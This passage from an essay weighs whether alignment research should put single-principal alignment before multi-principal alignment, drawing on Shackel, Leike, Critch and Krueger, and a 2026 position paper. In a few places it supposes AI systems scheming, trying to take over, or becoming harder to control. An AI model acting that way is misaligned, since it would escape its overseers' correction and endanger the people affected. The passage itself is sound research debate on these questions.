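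In a later post on the blog Practical Ethics, Shackel distinguishes a motte-and-bailey doctrine from a fallacy. A doctrine is a set of claims, while a fallacy is a bad argument, such as offering reasons for the modest claim as if they supported the bold one. If one person defends the modest claim and another asserts the bold one, it is unfair to accuse either of the fallacy. But it is fair to criticise people who declare support for the whole doctrine, even if they leave others to defend it.

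The accusation is unfair to authors who only limit the scope of a paper. Leike and colleagues set aside the question of whose preferences an agent should follow, but they didn't advise anyone else to do so, and they warned readers not to treat their proposal as a plan that would achieve alignment. It would be equally unfair to quote Critch and Krueger's phrase "the first and simplest prerequisite" as advice to postpone everything else, because in the same survey they call it wise to think in technical detail about settings with many people and many AIs before the world needs solutions.

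Gabriel says that some people tacitly assume the philosophical questions can wait, which is a reason to watch for the mistake. But he doesn't name anyone, so his remark is not evidence that any particular author has made it.

A lab can test whether an assistant follows instructions without first settling whose values count. The test needs some target, but telling the assistant to keep an empty flat at 20 degrees is enough. Critics of "one principal first" can make a similar mistake if they reason that every aligned AI needs a target, so researchers must settle whose values count before they do anything else.

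### Scope and policy

Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers should not conflate differences in scientific scope with differences in policy. Scope concerns which properties of an AI system a study examines or tries to change, while policy concerns which outcomes for society are worth pursuing or preventing. For example, a study of single users has the same scope whether a lab chose them because it considers their problems the most urgent or only because they are easier to recruit.

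Their own example is gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of people's influence to AI. This is a class of outcomes, so it doesn't determine which property of a model researchers should change. They might try to make chatbots flatter users less, so that fewer people become trapped in false beliefs. That may require chatbots to have better access to the facts and be more willing to contradict users. But someone who shares the worry about disempowerment could object that this lets AI companies override what people believe, which concentrates power. Better access to the facts could also make a misaligned AI more aware of its situation and harder to control.

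The paper's main argument is that "AI alignment" has several meanings, and that progress on one can set back another. The paper distinguishes AI that reliably does the tasks people give it, AI that doesn't make harmful social trends worse, and AI that doesn't try to take over. None of these corresponds exactly to alignment with one principal or alignment with many, but the paper's replies to three objections are relevant to the choice between the two.

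One objection is that people who disagree about alignment just have different values, or else share a single broad ideal. Jha and colleagues reply that no single ideal can cover aims that conflict, just as nothing can be both red all over and green all over. They add that almost nobody wants an AI takeover, so researchers who put another aim first must think a takeover implausible. That doesn't follow, because a researcher might think a takeover quite likely and still work on something else because they believe enough people are already trying to prevent it. Premise 1 of the argument for priority depends on this kind of judgment about marginal value.

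Another objection is that the different aims rarely conflict in practice. Jha and colleagues agree that some work serves several aims, such as filtering training data or having outsiders evaluate models. But they point out that even an evaluation can test for the wrong thing. An auditor might test whether a model can copy itself when the main worry is racial bias, or the reverse. They also report finding no positive argument in the published literature that the aims are broadly complementary. This fairly challenges the assumption that single-principal research always helps with the multi-principal problem. But it doesn't show that conflicts are common, and single-principal research is relevant as long as some of it helps.

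The remaining objection is that the paper offers no data. Jha and colleagues answer that researchers have to distinguish the aims before they can measure any trade-off between them. They cite a study which found that AI ethics and AI safety researchers mostly cite their own side, but note that it can't show whether the two sides' aims conflict. They also propose measurements that could, such as how much better a model gets at scheming when it is trained to make fewer factual errors. Researchers could similarly test whether making Marta's assistant more obedient to her makes it more or less willing to respect her neighbours' quiet hours. The answer would help them estimate marginal value, which they can't do through conceptual work alone.

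### The best argument on each side

A defender of "one principal first" can do without both the logical claim and the engineering claim:

1. Nobody can yet make AI agents reliably do what their developers want, and a similar failure by a far more capable AI could be irreversible for everyone.
2. Much of the work on this problem will help whatever target people eventually choose.
3. Companies won't do enough of this work soon enough, so additional researchers can do more good here than on the multi-principal problem.
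4. Once AI is reliable, the people it affects will still have the time and the power to decide how it should act for all of them.
5. So most effort should go to single-principal alignment now, and most multi-principal research can wait.

This version includes the word "most" because a few questions, such as who may shut a system down, can't be postponed. The principal can also be an institution that follows a charter. Premises 1 to 3 support priority, and if premise 4 is true, delay does little harm.

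The best objection grants that AI agents are unreliable, that an uncontrolled AI could kill everyone, and that work on the problem carries over. It even allows that companies will do too little of this work. It then continues:

1. Once AI is reliable, whoever controls it may settle the important questions before other people can respond.
2. Some multi-principal research takes years, and having it ready would change what happens, because governments could require its methods or rivals could commit to them beforehand.
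3. So a substantial share of effort should go to multi-principal alignment now, even at some cost to single-principal alignment.

The two sides differ on whether people will still have the time and the power to decide after AI becomes reliable. If they will, the defender can postpone most of the work with little loss. Otherwise, work that starts afterwards may come too late to matter. The objector also has to show that early research would change anything. Christiano doubted that it would if a group already had power and did not want to share it, but that doubt matters only if the defender's premise 4 is false.

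Critch and Krueger give historical examples on both sides. Scientists discovered in 1973 that chemicals called CFCs damage the ozone layer, and countries agreed on a treaty to ban their production 14 years later. Engineers with no formal hierarchy have agreed on the rules that run the internet. In the First World War, by contrast, armies had machine guns but had not adapted their tactics to them, and an unprecedented number of soldiers died. These cases show that both outcomes are possible, but they are too few and too unlike AI to show which is more likely. Critch and Krueger don't predict which will happen, but they recommend preparing anyway, because pessimism is most useful when it leads people to prevent the outcome they fear.

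A deliberate pause could make the defender's premise 4 true. The reader who wanted newcomers to study targets guessed that an international coalition with AI it could correct might hold back more powerful systems for about ten years. Someone replying in the same discussion warned that even an AI that shut down every unauthorised project might not gain much time, because the people in charge could be under pressure to move on. Researchers could do most of the postponed multi-principal work during a ten-year pause, but if the pause lasted only a few months, they would have to rely mainly on what they had finished before it began.
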